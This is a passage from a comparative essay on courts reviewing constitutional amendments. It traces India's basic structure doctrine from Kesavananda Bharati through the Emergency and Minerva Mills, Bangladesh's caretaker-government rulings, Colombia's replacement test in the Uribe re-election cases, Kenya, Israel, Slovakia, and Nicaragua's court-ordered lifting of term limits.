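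The worry is reasonable, especially after the Enabling Act, which also let a government depart from the constitution while its text stayed in place. But two dissenting judges made good points against the ruling. Vladimír Kůrka argued that an act for a single occasion can still supplement a constitution. Jan Musil denied that generality is an essential requirement of a democratic state, and in a related dissent he warned against lawyers becoming the "owners of the keys" to the law. Critics also said the Court had hardly considered proportionality. Shortening a parliament's term is very different from extending it, because it lets voters decide sooner.

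Some members of parliament considered declaring that the ruling had no effect, but parliament never did so. It quickly amended the constitution to add a general rule allowing dissolution. The Social Democrats then withdrew their support for early elections, saying they feared that the Court would annul those too.

Since then the Court has been much more cautious. In 2013 it refused to review a presidential amnesty that stopped criminal proceedings midway, although it hinted that it might act in an extreme case. It later rejected a challenge to the minimum age of 40 for senators, holding that Article 9 limits later amendments and does not let judges correct the original constitution. Preuss concludes that the Melčák ruling was more an exception than a guide to later practice, and that the clause will be safe only if most politicians and citizens share the values it protects.

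## India's basic structure doctrine

India's constitution of 1950 has no eternity clause, so its text exempts no provision from amendment. Article 368 lets parliament amend it by a two-thirds vote of the members present in each house, if that is also a majority of the house's full membership. Amendments on some subjects also need the consent of half the state legislatures. The limits that Indian courts enforce today arose from a dispute over land, and judges took more than twenty years to develop them.

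### From Shankari Prasad to Golaknath

After independence, state governments began to break up large estates. The owners went to court to defend their right to property, which was then a fundamental right under the constitution. Parliament responded with the First Amendment of 1951, which protected land reform from such challenges and created the Ninth Schedule, a list of statutes that no court could strike down for violating fundamental rights. The landowners then challenged the amendment in court. They argued that an amendment is a "law" under Article 13, which forbids the state to make any law that takes away or abridges a fundamental right.

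In *Shankari Prasad* (1951) the Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument. It read "law" in Article 13 as ordinary legislation, so parliament could amend the fundamental rights like any other part of the constitution. The Court came to the same result in *Sajjan Singh* (1965), but two of the five judges had doubts. One of them, J. R. Mudholkar, wondered whether changing a basic feature of the constitution would be amending it or rewriting part of it. He cited a 1963 judgment in which Pakistan's Supreme Court stopped the president from altering a fundamental feature of that country's constitution by decree.

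Two years later, in *Golaknath*, the Supreme Court reversed its earlier rulings by six votes to five. The majority held that an amendment was a law under Article 13, so parliament could no longer use one to cut back any fundamental right. Existing amendments stayed in force, since undoing them would have reopened land reform across the country.

This limit was clumsy because it protected a landlord's land as firmly as free speech, yet did not cover the rules on elections or the powers of the states, which are outside the chapter on fundamental rights. The judges had already heard a better idea. According to The Quint, the barrister M. K. Nambiar introduced the phrase "basic structure" in this case. He had drawn on Dietrich Conrad, a German legal scholar who lectured in Varanasi in 1965 on implied limits to the amending power and cited the Weimar Republic as one warning.

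### Thirteen judges in Kesavananda Bharati

Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's Congress party won more than two thirds of the seats in the lower house in 1971, and parliament began to undo *Golaknath*. The 24th Amendment exempted amendments from Article 13 and allowed parliament to add to, vary or repeal any provision. The 25th protected wealth redistribution laws from challenges based on certain fundamental rights, and barred courts from asking whether a law really served that purpose. The 29th put two Kerala land reform acts in the Ninth Schedule. Kesavananda Bharati, the head of a Hindu monastery in Kerala that stood to lose land, challenged all three.

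Thirteen judges heard the case over 68 days and decided it on 24 April 1973. They overruled *Golaknath*, so parliament could again amend fundamental rights. But they held, by seven votes to six, that parliament could not alter the constitution's basic structure.

The seven judges in the majority reasoned differently. Chief Justice S. M. Sikri and five others found implied limits in the preamble and the general scheme of the constitution, and would have protected the essence of the fundamental rights. The six dissenters found no limits. This left the decision to H. R. Khanna, who rejected the theory of implied limits and relied on the meaning of the word "amendment". He reasoned that Parliament could rewrite or repeal individual articles, but that the old constitution had to survive in recognisable form. Parliament could not, for example, replace democratic government with a dictatorship or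 a hereditary monarchy. He did not count the right to property as part of the basic structure, so land reform could continue.

Khanna's argument needs less theory than the delegation argument because it makes no claim about what the people intended in 1950. But it depends heavily on the meaning of "amendment", and the 24th Amendment, which the Court upheld, had just defined amending to include repeal. Khanna could answer that repealing an article is different from repealing a constitution. A. N. Ray, who dissented, raised the more practical objection that the constitution does not distinguish essential features from inessential ones, so judges would have to do it themselves.

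The judges in the majority described the basic structure differently. Sikri listed the supremacy of the constitution, a republican and democratic form of government, secularism, the separation of powers and federalism. Others added the unity of the country, the dignity of the individual and the duty to build a welfare state. That duty protects a social programme, which voters might reasonably want to change. None of the judges claimed that these lists were complete.

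Even the summary of the result was contentious. LegalFly's *Kesavananda Bharati v State of Kerala Case Summary* counts eleven separate opinions over more than 700 pages, and notes that only nine of the thirteen judges, including two who had dissented, signed the short statement headed "View by the Majority".

The government won almost everything it had asked for in the case. The Court struck down only the part of the 25th Amendment that barred review. Tommasini (2024), in *Judicial self-empowerment and unconstitutional constitutional amendments*, calls this kind of move an outcome strategy, in which a court claims a new power but gives the ruling coalition a win so that politicians have less reason to retaliate. He estimates that about two thirds of the courts that can review amendments gave themselves that power, without an explicit grant in the constitution's text.

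### Supersession and the prime minister's election

The government retaliated within a day of the ruling. Chief Justice Sikri was about to retire, and by convention the most senior remaining judge would succeed him. On 25 April the government announced that it had chosen Ray instead, passing over J. M. Shelat, K. S. Hegde and A. N. Grover, who then resigned. Wikipedia's *Kesavananda Bharati v. State of Kerala* lists all three in the majority and Ray among the dissenters. The new doctrine didn't help the three judges, because the government had broken a convention without amending the constitution.

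The doctrine's first real test concerned Indira Gandhi's seat in parliament. Raj Narain, who lost to her in the 1971 election, challenged the result in court. In June 1975 the Allahabad High Court annulled her election for corrupt practices, mainly the use of public officials in her campaign, and barred her from elected office for six years. On 25 June the president proclaimed a national emergency on her advice, and her government jailed opposition leaders and censored the press. In August, with many opposition members in prison, parliament quickly passed the 39th Amendment. It removed disputes over the prime minister's election from the ordinary courts and declared Gandhi's election valid despite the High Court's judgment.

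That November, in *Indira Nehru Gandhi v. Raj Narain*, the Supreme Court struck down the clause that validated her election. This was the first time it used the doctrine to annul part of an amendment, according to The Hindu's *Validity of law cannot be challenged for violating Basic Structure* (2024). Khanna relied on free and fair elections, which he considered essential to democracy. Other judges objected that parliament had decided one person's lawsuit by decree, without applying any law to it. The Czech court had a similar worry in the Melčák case. Four of the five judges in the Indian case, including Ray, had dissented in *Kesavananda* but applied its rule because it was binding.

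Gandhi still kept her seat. Besides passing the amendment, parliament had retroactively rewritten the election statute so that the conduct the High Court had condemned no longer counted as corrupt. The Supreme Court accepted the rewritten statute and overturned the High Court's judgment. The Hindu reports that the majority refused to test an ordinary statute against the basic structure. The government had failed to protect her seat with an amendment, which needed a two-thirds majority, but succeeded with a statute that needed only a simple majority.

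The Supreme Court confirmed this rule in November 2024, when it upheld the state of Uttar Pradesh's power to regulate madrasas, or Islamic schools. Chief Justice D. Y. Chandrachud reasoned that democracy, federalism and secularism are undefined concepts, so someone who challenges a statute for breaching secularism must point to a constitutional article that protects secularism. The rule is sensible for most statutes, because courts can already test them against the constitution's text. But it leaves a gap where the text barely covers a matter that decides elections. German law leaves a similar gap for its voting system. The rule is also less strict in practice than in theory. In November 2025 the Court struck down key parts of a statute on tribunals because they breached the separation of powers and judicial independence, which judges usually count as part of the basic structure.

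### The Emergency

Within days of deciding the election case, Ray convened thirteen judges to reconsider *Kesavananda*. He dissolved the bench after two days, when it became unclear who had asked for the review.

In April 1976 the same court decided *ADM Jabalpur*, its most notorious case. The government had detained thousands of people without trial, and a presidential order had suspended their right to go to court to enforce the guarantee of life and personal liberty. Nine High Courts had ruled that they could still examine whether a detention was lawful. The Supreme Court held, by four votes to one, that detainees could not challenge their detention even if an official had acted illegally or out of malice. During the hearing Khanna asked the attorney general whether there would be a remedy if a policeman killed someone for personal reasons. The attorney general said there would be none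 while the Emergency lasted.

Khanna alone dissented. In January 1977 the government passed him over for chief justice, and he resigned too. The Court formally overruled *ADM Jabalpur* only in 2017.

The Emergency shows how narrow the doctrine is. Gandhi took most of her powers from provisions that had been in the constitution since 1950, which allowed the president to proclaim an emergency and suspend the enforcement of rights. The doctrine applied only to amendments, so judges could not use it to review those provisions. The Supreme Court could have protected the detainees by reading the presidential order more narrowly, as the High Courts had done, but this required judicial independence, which the government had been punishing since 1973.

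Parliament also changed the constitution's text through the 42nd Amendment of 1976, which lengthened parliament's term from five years to six and tried to abolish judicial review of amendments. It added two clauses to Article 368. One barred courts from questioning an amendment on any ground, and the other declared that the amending power had no limits. Voters voted Gandhi out in March 1977, before any court had ruled on those clauses. The next government repealed much of the 42nd Amendment and proposed requiring a referendum to change certain basic features, but the upper house rejected the proposal.

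The two clauses reached the Supreme Court in *Minerva Mills*, a case about a nationalised textile company. In 1980, with Gandhi back in office, the Court held that section 55, which contained the clauses, was void because it exceeded the amending power. Chief Justice Y. V. Chandrachud, another of the *Kesavananda* dissenters, reasoned that a limited amending power is itself a basic feature of the constitution, and that the holder of a limited power cannot use it to make that power unlimited. This is how the delegation argument rules out the double amendment, and all five judges agreed with it. By four to one, they also struck down section 4, which had given laws serving any of the constitution's policy goals priority over the rights to equality and basic freedoms.

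Parliament had also been getting around the doctrine by adding statutes to the Ninth Schedule, which shielded them from judicial review. In *I.R. Coelho* (2007), Chief Justice Sabharwal ruled that courts may review laws added after 24 April 1973, the date of the *Kesavananda* judgment, and strike them down if they damage the basic structure.

The doctrine did little to protect against Indira Gandhi while she was ruling by emergency powers. Judges used it to strike down one clause about her own election, and she did not need that clause. The doctrine was probably more valuable in *Minerva Mills*, where the judges struck down clauses that would have let any later government with enough votes abolish elections without a legal challenge.

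### Who appoints the judges

Under the constitution, the president appoints senior judges after consulting the chief justice. In 1993 the Supreme Court interpreted this to mean that the chief justice and a few senior colleagues make the final decision. The constitution does not mention this group, which is called the collegium. Parliament tried to replace the collegium through the 99th Amendment of 2014, which it passed almost unanimously and more than half the states ratified. The amendment set up a commission made up of the chief justice, two senior judges, the law minister and two "eminent persons". Any two members could block an appointment.

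The Supreme Court struck down the amendment in October 2015 by four votes to one. The majority held that judicial independence is part of the basic structure and requires judges to have the decisive say in appointments. They objected to the minister's seat on the commission because the government is the most frequent litigant in their courts. They also objected to giving a veto to two people whose qualifications the amendment did not define. Jasti Chelameswar, the dissenter, agreed that independence was essential but did not accept that judges had to control appointments to secure it. He also criticised the collegium's secrecy. The finance minister, Arun Jaitley, called the result a "tyranny of the unelected".

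The charge that the judges were protecting their own power is hard to dismiss. They had created the collegium themselves, and then ruled that parliament could not replace it with a body on which judges had only half the seats. In Germany the two chambers of parliament elect the Constitutional Court's judges, and few people conclude that the court lacks independence. Roznai's principle that nobody should judge the limits of their own power also counts against the judges. In their defence, the events of 1973 and 1977 had shown how an Indian government could misuse control over promotions. But that risk is a better argument for a narrower ruling, such as one against the two-member veto, than for the collegium.

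### Pakistan and Bangladesh

Kenya's Supreme Court rejected the basic structure doctrine in 2022, but judges in India's neighbours took it up. In Pakistan, the source of Mudholkar's idea, the Supreme Court identified "salient features" of the constitution in 1997, including federalism, parliamentary democracy with Islamic provisions, and an independent judiciary. In 2015 most of its judges held that they could review amendments, despite a 1985 clause barring such review. General Zia-ul-Haq's regime had added the clause, which used nearly the same words as India's 42nd Amendment. The Court then upheld, by eleven votes to six, an amendment that let military courts try civilians for terrorism. It never annulled an amendment for violating these features before Pakistan abolished judicial review of amendments.

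Bangladeshi judges have used the doctrine much more boldly. In 1989 the Appellate Division, the upper chamber of the Supreme Court, struck down part of the Eighth Amendment, which had split the High Court among several cities. It held that the change conflicted with the state's unitary structure. Mahtab (2026) observes in *A Moderate Account of Constituent Power* that the judges treated the constituent power as one the people had used once, at the founding, and would not use again until another revolution.

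The doctrine then became part of a dispute over who should govern during an election. The Supreme Court of Bangladesh's *Dr. Badiul Alam Mojumder and others versus Abdul Mannan Khan and others* begins its history of the dispute with the fall of the military ruler Hussain Muhammad Ershad in December 1990, when the chief justice became acting president to oversee a fair election. The Awami League, then in opposition, wanted a permanent arrangement of this kind, and the governing Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP) resisted. In 1994, 147 opposition members resigned from parliament. All the major opposition parties boycotted the February 1996 election, and the new parliament passed the 13th Amendment by 268 votes to none and dissolved itself four days later. Under the amendment, a non-party caretaker government, normally led by a retired chief justice, would run the country between parliaments.

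The elections of 1996, 2001 and 2008 under this system were far more credible than most that Bangladesh had held. But the system had faults. The last caretaker government, backed by the army, stayed for almost two years instead of the roughly 90 days envisaged under the amendment.

In May 2011 the Appellate Division annulled the 13th Amendment by four votes to three. The majority held that rule by unelected people violated the republic's democratic character, and that the prospect of becoming head of government might compromise a chief justice. The court's brief order allowed two more elections under the old system, but the Awami League, now in power, did not wait for the full judgment, and parliament abolished the system the following month through the 15th Amendment. The amendment also added Article 7B, which made large parts of the constitution unamendable, and Article 7A, which made it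 a grave crime to subvert the constitution or undermine citizens' confidence in it. Opposition boycotts and doubts about fairness damaged the next three elections, and a mass uprising drove the government out in August 2024.

That December the High Court struck down parts of the 15th Amendment. Mahbub (2025), writing for the Court in *Dr. Badiul Alam Majumdar & ors Vs. Government of Bangladesh & ors*, held that abolishing caretaker governments had destroyed democracy, a basic structure of the constitution. She also annulled the removal of a rule requiring a referendum to change the preamble and some central articles. Deleting such a rule is the first step of a double amendment, and Parliament had done it without asking the voters. She struck down Article 7A partly because it defined the crime too vaguely.

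Her treatment of Article 7B seems stranger at first, because she used an unwritten limit on amendments to annul a written one. She reasoned that the article had taken away later parliaments' power to amend the constitution. The delegation argument supports her here, since one parliament has no authority to narrow the power of the next. But a parliament also created the caretaker system, in 1996, and Mahbub put that system beyond the amending power of later parliaments.

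The Appellate Division tried to resolve this when it unanimously reversed its own 2011 ruling on 20 November 2025. It published its reasons the following March. According to Mahtab, the Court reasoned that the people had used their constituent power again in the mass movement of 1990, and that parliament had later put their will into legal form. The Court compared the basic structure to a building that suffers "wear and tear" and needs reinforcement. On this view, an amendment that reinforces democracy can become as unamendable as democracy itself. This gives the judges a reason to treat 1996 differently from 2011, but it makes the doctrine very elastic. Mahtab asks how anyone could tell which later amendments have the same status, and who would stop politicians from claiming it for their own amendments. The opposition had also boycotted the parliament that supposedly expressed a national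 consensus, so the evidence of consensus has to come from street protests and the parties' later conduct.

Khan (2025), in *Judicial Authority and Democratic Legitimacy*, is harsher. He thinks each ruling can be read as suiting the government of the day, since the 2011 judgment helped the Awami League keep control of elections and the later ones met the demands of the uprising. He also objects that the Court revived the system but exempted the coming election, which the interim government was to run, without a good legal reason. The 2025 judgment is also uncomfortable because two of the judges had earlier ties to the issue. Mahbub had decided the High Court case. Chief Justice Syed Refaat Ahmed, who wrote the judgment, discussed at length a compromise that his late father had proposed in 1995, and quoted his own earlier plea for a caretaker government. These problems don't make the result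 wrong, and Khan himself allows that the caretaker system probably makes elections fairer, but they make it difficult to say what Bangladesh's basic structure was in 2011 or will be in 2040.

On 9 July 2026 the Appellate Division dismissed the appeals over the 15th Amendment, so the High Court's ruling stands. According to Prothom Alo's *SC verdict upholds reinstatement of caretaker govt and referendum provisions*, the appellants included the civil society campaigner Badiul Alam Majumdar, who had brought the original case and asked the High Court to annul the whole amendment. Bangla Mirror's *Appellate Division upholds HC verdict restoring caretaker govt, referendum in constitution* (2026) reports that, according to a lawyer in the case, it was now up to parliament to settle everything else in the amendment, including the preamble and the articles on state principles. The caretaker system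 itself may be harder for parliament to settle, because the July Charter, the reform agreement that followed the uprising, proposes a different model, and the Court has declared the system a basic feature without saying how much of its design parliament may still change.

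## Judicial review of amendments in Colombia, Kenya, Israel and Slovakia

Colombia's Constitutional Court has tried to make its decisions about the constitution's core more predictable by following fixed steps. The 1991 constitution has no eternity clause, and the Court has never set a closed list of basic features. It asks whether an amendment has replaced the constitution with a different one. In 2005 the Court applied this replacement test and let President Álvaro Uribe run for a second term, and in 2010 it used the test to block a referendum that could have given him a third.

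### The replacement test

The Court announced the doctrine in ruling C-551 of 2003, about Uribe's proposed referendum on a package of political and spending reforms. Tommasini notes that the constitution lets the Court review only whether an amendment followed the correct procedure. The Court therefore presented the delegation argument as a point about procedure, reasoning that a body can't validly use a procedure to do something it has no power to do. Its examples of replacing the constitution were introducing a totalitarian state, a dictatorship or a monarchy.

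Turkey's court made a similar move in the headscarf case, but the Colombian version strains the text less, because the Turkish constitution defines what counts as form while the Colombian one leaves "procedure" undefined. The history gives the Colombian judges less support. Tommasini finds that Colombia's Supreme Court had clearly established a power to review amendments under the 1886 constitution. The drafters of 1991 could have confirmed a broad power, but they wrote a clause about procedure.

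Most of Uribe's referendum questions survived the ruling, so he had little reason to fight it.

Ramírez Cleves (2025), in *Limits and methodological criteria for the substitution of the Constitution doctrine*, traces the steps of the test to a ruling of 2004, C-970, and finds them refined in C-1040 the year after. They are roughly these:

1. The Court states the essential element that the amendment supposedly removes. It must draw this element from several provisions, and explain why the 1991 constitution would lose its identity without it.
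2. It states what the amendment puts in the element's place.
3. It compares the two. They will always differ, so the question is whether they are so opposed that they are incompatible.
4. If they are, the amendment has replaced the constitution, at least in part, and is void. Otherwise it stands.

The Corte Constitucional's *C 303 10*, a 2010 ruling, distinguishes this limit from an eternity clause. Nobody may replace the constitution by amendment, but any provision can be amended. Congress may modify or even contradict an essential element, as long as it doesn't substitute something incompatible. How much room this gives Congress in practice depends on how broadly the Court describes the element in the first step, as the two rulings on re-election show.

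### A second term and a third

The 1991 constitution barred anyone who had been president from winning the office again. In 2004 Congress amended it to allow a second term, including for Uribe, the sitting president. If the essential element were that a president serves only once, because incumbents tend to entrench themselves, the amendment would replace that element with its opposite and fail. In C-1040 the Court chose a much broader element, a democratic state under the rule of law with separate powers and equal political rights. It reasoned that voters would still choose their president freely, the courts and oversight bodies would keep all their powers, the executive would gain no new ones, and a statute would give the opposition guarantees in the campaign. Under that broader element, a two-term limit modified the old system rather than replacing it, so the amendment was valid.

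Ramírez Cleves reports that the Court annulled one clause of the amendment because lawmaking belongs to the legislature. The clause required the Council of State, the highest administrative court, to write the rules on campaign guarantees if Congress failed to pass a statute on them in time or the Court struck that statute down. It is odd that a stopgap that might never have been used counted as replacing the separation of powers, while doubling the time a president could stay in office did not. This may be because the test distinguishes between kinds of change but is bad at measuring how much a change matters.

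Uribe won again in 2006. Two years later the Supreme Court convicted a member of Congress, Yidis Medina, of taking a bribe for her vote on the amendment at a crucial committee stage, but the amendment stayed in force.

Uribe's supporters then collected signatures for another change. The Congreso de Colombia's *Ley 1354 de 2009* (2009) called a referendum on whether to allow anyone twice elected president to be elected for one more term. Uribe was the only living person who had been elected twice. The Colectivo de Abogados argued in its brief to the Court, *Intervencion ciudadana referendo 2009* (2009), that the change would benefit the sitting president personally and make the presidential system authoritarian and even totalitarian.

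In C-141, the Court held by seven votes to two that the law breached several structural principles. According to the Corte Constitucional's *Comunicado No. 9* (2010), these were the separation of powers with its checks and balances, alternation in office after fixed terms, equality, and the rule that laws must be general and abstract.

Much of the argument on checks and balances concerned appointments. The drafters of the 1991 constitution gave many officials terms that did not match the president's, so that a president would work with people a predecessor had helped choose. At the central bank, for example, the president appoints five of the seven board members but may replace only two in each four-year term, so he would need a third term to choose all five. He also proposes the candidates for chief prosecutor, ombudsman and three of the nine seats on the Constitutional Court, whose judges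 serve eight years. After twelve years in office, a president would have helped choose most of the people meant to check him. The two dissenters, Jorge Pretelt and Mauricio González, had joined the Court from lists that Uribe drew up.

This seems a much better application of the test than simply asserting that twelve years is too long, because it identifies a mechanism that stops working. But the same mechanism was already failing at eight years, since four of five board members is a majority, and the Court had accepted that in 2005. A defender can say that C-1040 had already allowed all the weakening that was permissible, but the four steps give a judge no way to determine where that limit lies.

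Another objection was that the people themselves would decide. The Court treated a referendum held under the constitution's amendment rules as an exercise of the amending power, so the same limit applied. The rules give this view some support. Ramírez Cleves explains that a majority of those voting could pass an amendment if turnout exceeded a quarter of the electoral roll, so slightly more than an eighth of registered voters would have been enough. The Court also reviewed the law before the vote, so it never had to overturn a result.

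How far the decision in C-141 depended on the replacement test is uncertain, because the Court found many other defects. The Corte Constitucional reported that the campaign for signatures had spent over six times the legal maximum and taken individual donations of up to nearly thirty times the limit, through an association with no authority to collect them. Congress began work without the certificate that these limits had been respected. Citizens making up 14.59 per cent of the electoral roll had signed a text allowing a president to return to office after a gap, but a Senate committee changed it to allow a third consecutive term. The lower house held a special session at five past midnight, more than eighteen hours before the decree calling the session appeared in the official gazette.

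A court that checked only procedure could have annulled the law on those grounds. The finding on replacement mattered more for the future, because Uribe's supporters could have fixed the procedural errors and tried again, but an amendment that replaces the constitution is invalid even if it follows the amendment procedure correctly.

### Why Uribe complied

Uribe accepted the ruling the day it came out. His acceptance was not inevitable, because he was still very popular, had a large majority in Congress, and had spent years quarrelling with the judiciary. Indira Gandhi, by contrast, had retaliated against India's judges within a day of the basic structure ruling.

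Tommasini explains judicial power over amendments by how difficult and risky a backlash would be, and argues that courts can make one harder by choosing when to rule. His theory fits Uribe's position well. The ruling came about three months before the presidential election, which left little time to start again. If Uribe had defied it, he would have been running without a legal candidacy, and the electoral authorities, the army and foreign governments would have had to decide whether to go along.

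Uribe's allies also had less to lose than he did, and a third term would have kept those with ambitions of their own waiting. Juan Manuel Santos, his former defence minister, was ready to run, and won that June with 69 per cent of the vote in the second round. Germán Vargas Lleras, the leader of Cambio Radical, was also a candidate for president, and the Court's list of irregularities includes five deputies who had voted against that party's instructions.

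The ruling still mattered, because without it the referendum might have gone ahead, and Uribe would probably have won. But it restrained a president whose side could keep power without him, in a country where he had not taken over the courts. It is weak evidence that a court could restrain a ruler who expects to lose everything, perhaps including his liberty, when he leaves office.

Congress restored the limit of a single term in 2015.

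### How much the test constrains judges

By Ramírez Cleves's count, the Court had used the doctrine ten times by 2021 to annul all or part of an amendment. Few of these cases resembled C-141. The Court twice struck down amendments that favoured temporary civil servants in the competition for permanent posts, holding that they replaced the principle of merit. In 2021 it annulled an amendment allowing life imprisonment, with a review after 25 years, for people who murder or rape children, holding that it replaced the principle of a state founded on human dignity. Many democracies have life sentences with review, and it is hard to believe that allowing them would have given Colombia a different constitution.

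Ramírez Cleves summarises Carlos Bernal Pulido's objection that the essential elements aren't specified anywhere and that the Court alone decides when an amendment has replaced one. The steps were supposed to reduce this discretion, but the Court has kept changing them. When it reviewed amendments for the peace agreement with the FARC guerrillas, it weighed peace against the rights of victims, and in effect rewrote one amendment by attaching conditions to it. In another case it asked whether an amendment had truly changed anything and whether it favoured particular people. In 2017 it held that the result should also be in tune with the times the nation was going through, a standard that does little to limit its discretion. Ramírez Cleves would keep the method because it forces judges to explain themselves, but he wants the Court to stop altering it from case to case.

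Cruz Rodríguez argues in *Rigidez constitucional ¿flexible?* that the Court has used the doctrine both to prevent the concentration of power and to defend its own institutional position. Two 2016 rulings support the second claim. The Court annulled changes by which Congress had set up a new body to run the judiciary and a commission to investigate senior judges, including those of the Constitutional Court. It had a serious argument against the commission, since a body created only to discipline top judges could easily be used to intimidate them. But the judges were deciding who should supervise judges, as in India's dispute over appointments.

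Landau and Dixon have proposed a narrower doctrine. A court would annul an amendment only if it posed a substantial threat to the core of democracy, which includes competitive elections and the institutions that keep them competitive. The court would also check its judgment by asking how other constitutional democracies handle the matter. If many of them have a rule like the amendment's, the court has probably mistaken an unwelcome policy for a threat to democracy.

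Under this approach, the amendment allowing a first re-election would easily stand, because two consecutive terms are common in presidential democracies. The court could still strike down the amendment allowing a third consecutive term, because three are much rarer and Uribe's appointments would supply the required threat. That is the Colombian ruling most worth keeping. The proposal would drop several unnecessary rulings, and the civil service and life imprisonment amendments would both stand.

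Comparisons with other countries can mislead, however. Germany has no term limit for its chancellor, but parliament can dismiss a chancellor at any time, so the German rule is a poor guide to whether a president needs a term limit. An aspiring autocrat can also copy rules from several countries that are each harmless where they come from but harmful in combination. Some scholars therefore want judges to drop their usual restraint and weigh the cumulative effect of several amendments, according to *Eternity Clauses and Electoral Democracy* (2024), though the chapter expresses scepticism that unamendability is the answer to democratic decline.

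### Kenya

Kenya's courts at first adopted the Indian doctrine but in the end rejected it. The Building Bridges Initiative grew out of a 2018 truce between President Uhuru Kenyatta and his main rival, Raila Odinga. Its bill proposed more than 70 changes to the 2010 constitution, including a new post of prime minister and 70 more constituencies. In 2021 the High Court and then the Court of Appeal blocked the bill. They held that the constitution had a basic structure, which the people could alter only by exercising constituent power through civic education, public consultation, a constituent assembly and a referendum.

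On 31 March 2022 the Supreme Court rejected this part of their reasoning by six votes to one. Kenya's constitution already lists the subjects that need special protection, including the bill of rights, the president's term and the independence of the judiciary, and requires a referendum to change them. The majority saw no reason to add a procedure that isn't in the text.

The bill failed anyway. Its promoters had used the popular initiative, which starts with a million signatures. The Court held that the constitution reserves this route for citizens and that the president had been behind the bill. It also found that the public had not been given a proper say on the new constituencies.

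The Kenyan ruling is easier to defend than most of the Colombian ones because the judges could cite written rules and the people can still lawfully change any part of the constitution. But it gives the constitution less protection. A president might avoid the first objection by staying out of the signature campaign, and the referendum needs only a simple majority, with a turnout of at least 20 per cent in half of the counties.

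### Israel

The delegation argument is harder to apply in Israel, where the parliament, the Knesset, makes both the constitution and ordinary laws. Israel has a series of Basic Laws instead of a single constitutional text, and the Knesset can amend most of them by simple majority. In July 2023 the governing coalition amended one to stop all courts from reviewing whether decisions of the government and its ministers were reasonable. The vote was 64 to 0, with the opposition boycotting. Earlier that year, judges had used the reasonableness standard against the appointment of Aryeh Deri, a party leader with a recent tax conviction, as a minister.

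All fifteen judges of the Supreme Court heard the challenge and ruled on 1 January 2024. Twelve held that the Court may review Basic Laws, at least in extreme cases where the Knesset exceeds its constituent authority. Eight voted to annul the amendment, so at least four judges accepted the power but did not think this case justified using it. Esther Hayut, who wrote the leading opinion, reasoned that the Knesset may not deny Israel's character as a Jewish and democratic state, and that the amendment severely damaged the separation of powers and the rule of law.

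Hayut and another judge in the majority, Anat Baron, had retired in October, and the law gave them three months to finish pending judgments. Without their votes, the amendment would have survived by seven votes to six.

Landau and Dixon's comparison is inconclusive. Many democracies manage without a reasonableness standard as broad as Israel's, but most have other checks that Israel lacks, such as a second chamber, a federal structure or a constitution that a bare majority can't amend, so removing one check matters more in Israel.

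The government did not defy the ruling, but it changed how judges are chosen. In March 2025 the Knesset amended the Basic Law on the judiciary again, by 67 votes to one, with most of the opposition absent. The amendment replaces the bar association's two members on the nine-member selection committee with lawyers chosen by the coalition and the opposition, and ends the sitting judges' ability to block appointments to the Supreme Court. It applies from the next Knesset, which Israelis had to elect by the end of October 2026. The justice minister, Yariv Levin, also refused to recognise Isaac Amit, one of the eight judges in the majority, as the Court's new president. Future judges will decide whether to use the power that twelve judges claimed in 2024.

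### Slovakia

Slovakia's parliament took away the Constitutional Court's power to review constitutional amendments after the Court had used it. In 2014 parliament had amended the constitution to require judges and judicial candidates to pass vetting based on information from the National Security Authority, an executive agency. The Court annulled these provisions on 30 January 2019, holding that the constitution has an implicit core, including judicial independence, which parliament may not amend away. The terms of nine of the Court's thirteen judges ended about two weeks later.

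Letting a security agency supply the evidence against judges was a real danger. But Slovakia's Constitutional Court had no written clause to rely on, and it first used its new power in a case about judges, which made the ruling easy to attack. In December 2020 a new government, elected on a promise to fight corruption, including in the courts, passed a judicial reform that included an amendment barring the Court from reviewing constitutional acts. India's Supreme Court struck down a similar clause in *Minerva Mills*, but it had seven years of precedent to rely on, and the government that wrote the clause had lost an election before the ruling.

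In September 2025, under Prime Minister Robert Fico, Slovakia's parliament amended the constitution to recognise only two sexes and to give Slovak law priority over European Union law in matters of national identity. The amendment passed with exactly the 90 votes it needed. Under the constitutional text adopted in 2020, the Constitutional Court may not examine whether such an amendment breaches the unamendable core it identified in 2019.

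## Courts that abolished presidential term limits

Slovakia's parliament removed a power of review that constrained it. A government that controls the judges has less reason to do this, because it can use the power itself. Between 2009 and 2021, courts in Nicaragua, Honduras, Bolivia and El Salvador lifted term limits that would have forced their presidents to leave office. Three of the four courts relied on doctrines that other judges had developed to protect democracy.

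*Abusive Judicial Review* (Landau and Dixon, 2020) uses its title phrase for court decisions that intentionally attack the core of electoral democracy. Honest mistakes and rulings that merely help one party don't qualify. Judges rarely admit to bad intentions, so Landau and Dixon look for indirect evidence, such as a recent takeover of the court, odd handling of the case, or reasoning that turns a doctrine against its purpose.

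A ruler may turn to the courts to end term limits because opponents and foreign governments often accept from judges what they would resist from a president, and because regional organisations can punish an open breach of the constitution. In the weak form of this practice, judges approve what politicians have done, as when courts in Venezuela and Ecuador let presidents abolish term limits through the easiest amendment procedure available. In the strong form, judges remove the limits themselves.

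### Nicaragua

President Daniel Ortega of Nicaragua governed in the 1980s and returned to office in January 2007. Article 147 of the constitution barred consecutive re-election and limited everyone to two terms in a lifetime, and both rules prevented him from running in 2011. He tried to change the article but lacked the votes in the legislature. The two main parties had divided the Supreme Court between them in a pact around 2000, and the opposition held three of the six seats in its Constitutional Chamber.

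In October 2009 Ortega and more than a hundred mayors from his party, who faced a similar ban, took the matter to the Constitutional Chamber, which ruled within days. According to Landau and Dixon, the judges received formal notice of the vote only after working hours, and only those on Ortega's side had been informally warned. The three opposition judges did not appear, government supporters replaced them, and the decision was unanimous.

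The Chamber began by noting that the 1987 constitution had guaranteed equality and the right to stand for election, and had set no term limit. A 1995 amendment added the limit. The Chamber thought this amendment discriminated against presidents and mayors, since members of the legislature could stand for re-election indefinitely. It reasoned that a body with only the power to amend could not take away a fundamental right, so Article 147 did not apply.

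This is a poor use of the delegation argument, because a term limit treats all presidents alike and leaves every citizen with a vote. Legislators are also a weak comparison, because none of them commands the army or chooses the heads of other institutions.

Ortega won in 2011, and his party won enough seats to delete the limit by formal amendment in 2014. He won again in 2016. Police arrested seven would-be opponents before the 2021 election, which he also won. In January 2025 the legislature rewrote much of the constitution. The changes made his wife, Rosario Murillo, co-president and lengthened the term from five years to six, which moved the November 2026 election to 2027.

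### Honduras and the unconstitutional constitution

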